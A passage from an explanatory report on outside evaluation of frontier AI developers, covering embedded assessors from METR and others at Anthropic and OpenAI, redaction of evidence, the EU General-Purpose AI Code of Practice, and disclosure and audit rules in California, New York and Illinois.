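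Some outside assessors now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

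Even when an assessor has the right to publish, readers may not be able to check its conclusions. When METR reported in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. An assessor can still tell readers whether the redacted evidence supports the company's claims, which is more than they could learn from the company alone.

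Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess the risk of cyber attacks, to try as hard as realistic attackers would to bring out a model's abilities, and to report to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

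US state laws focus more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes a similar law that takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

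These state laws give developers a lot of freedom to choose their tests. The developer in the invented case could probably meet California's disclosure rules with its 520 prompts and ten range attempts, as long as it described them accurately and hadn't committed to more testing in its published framework.
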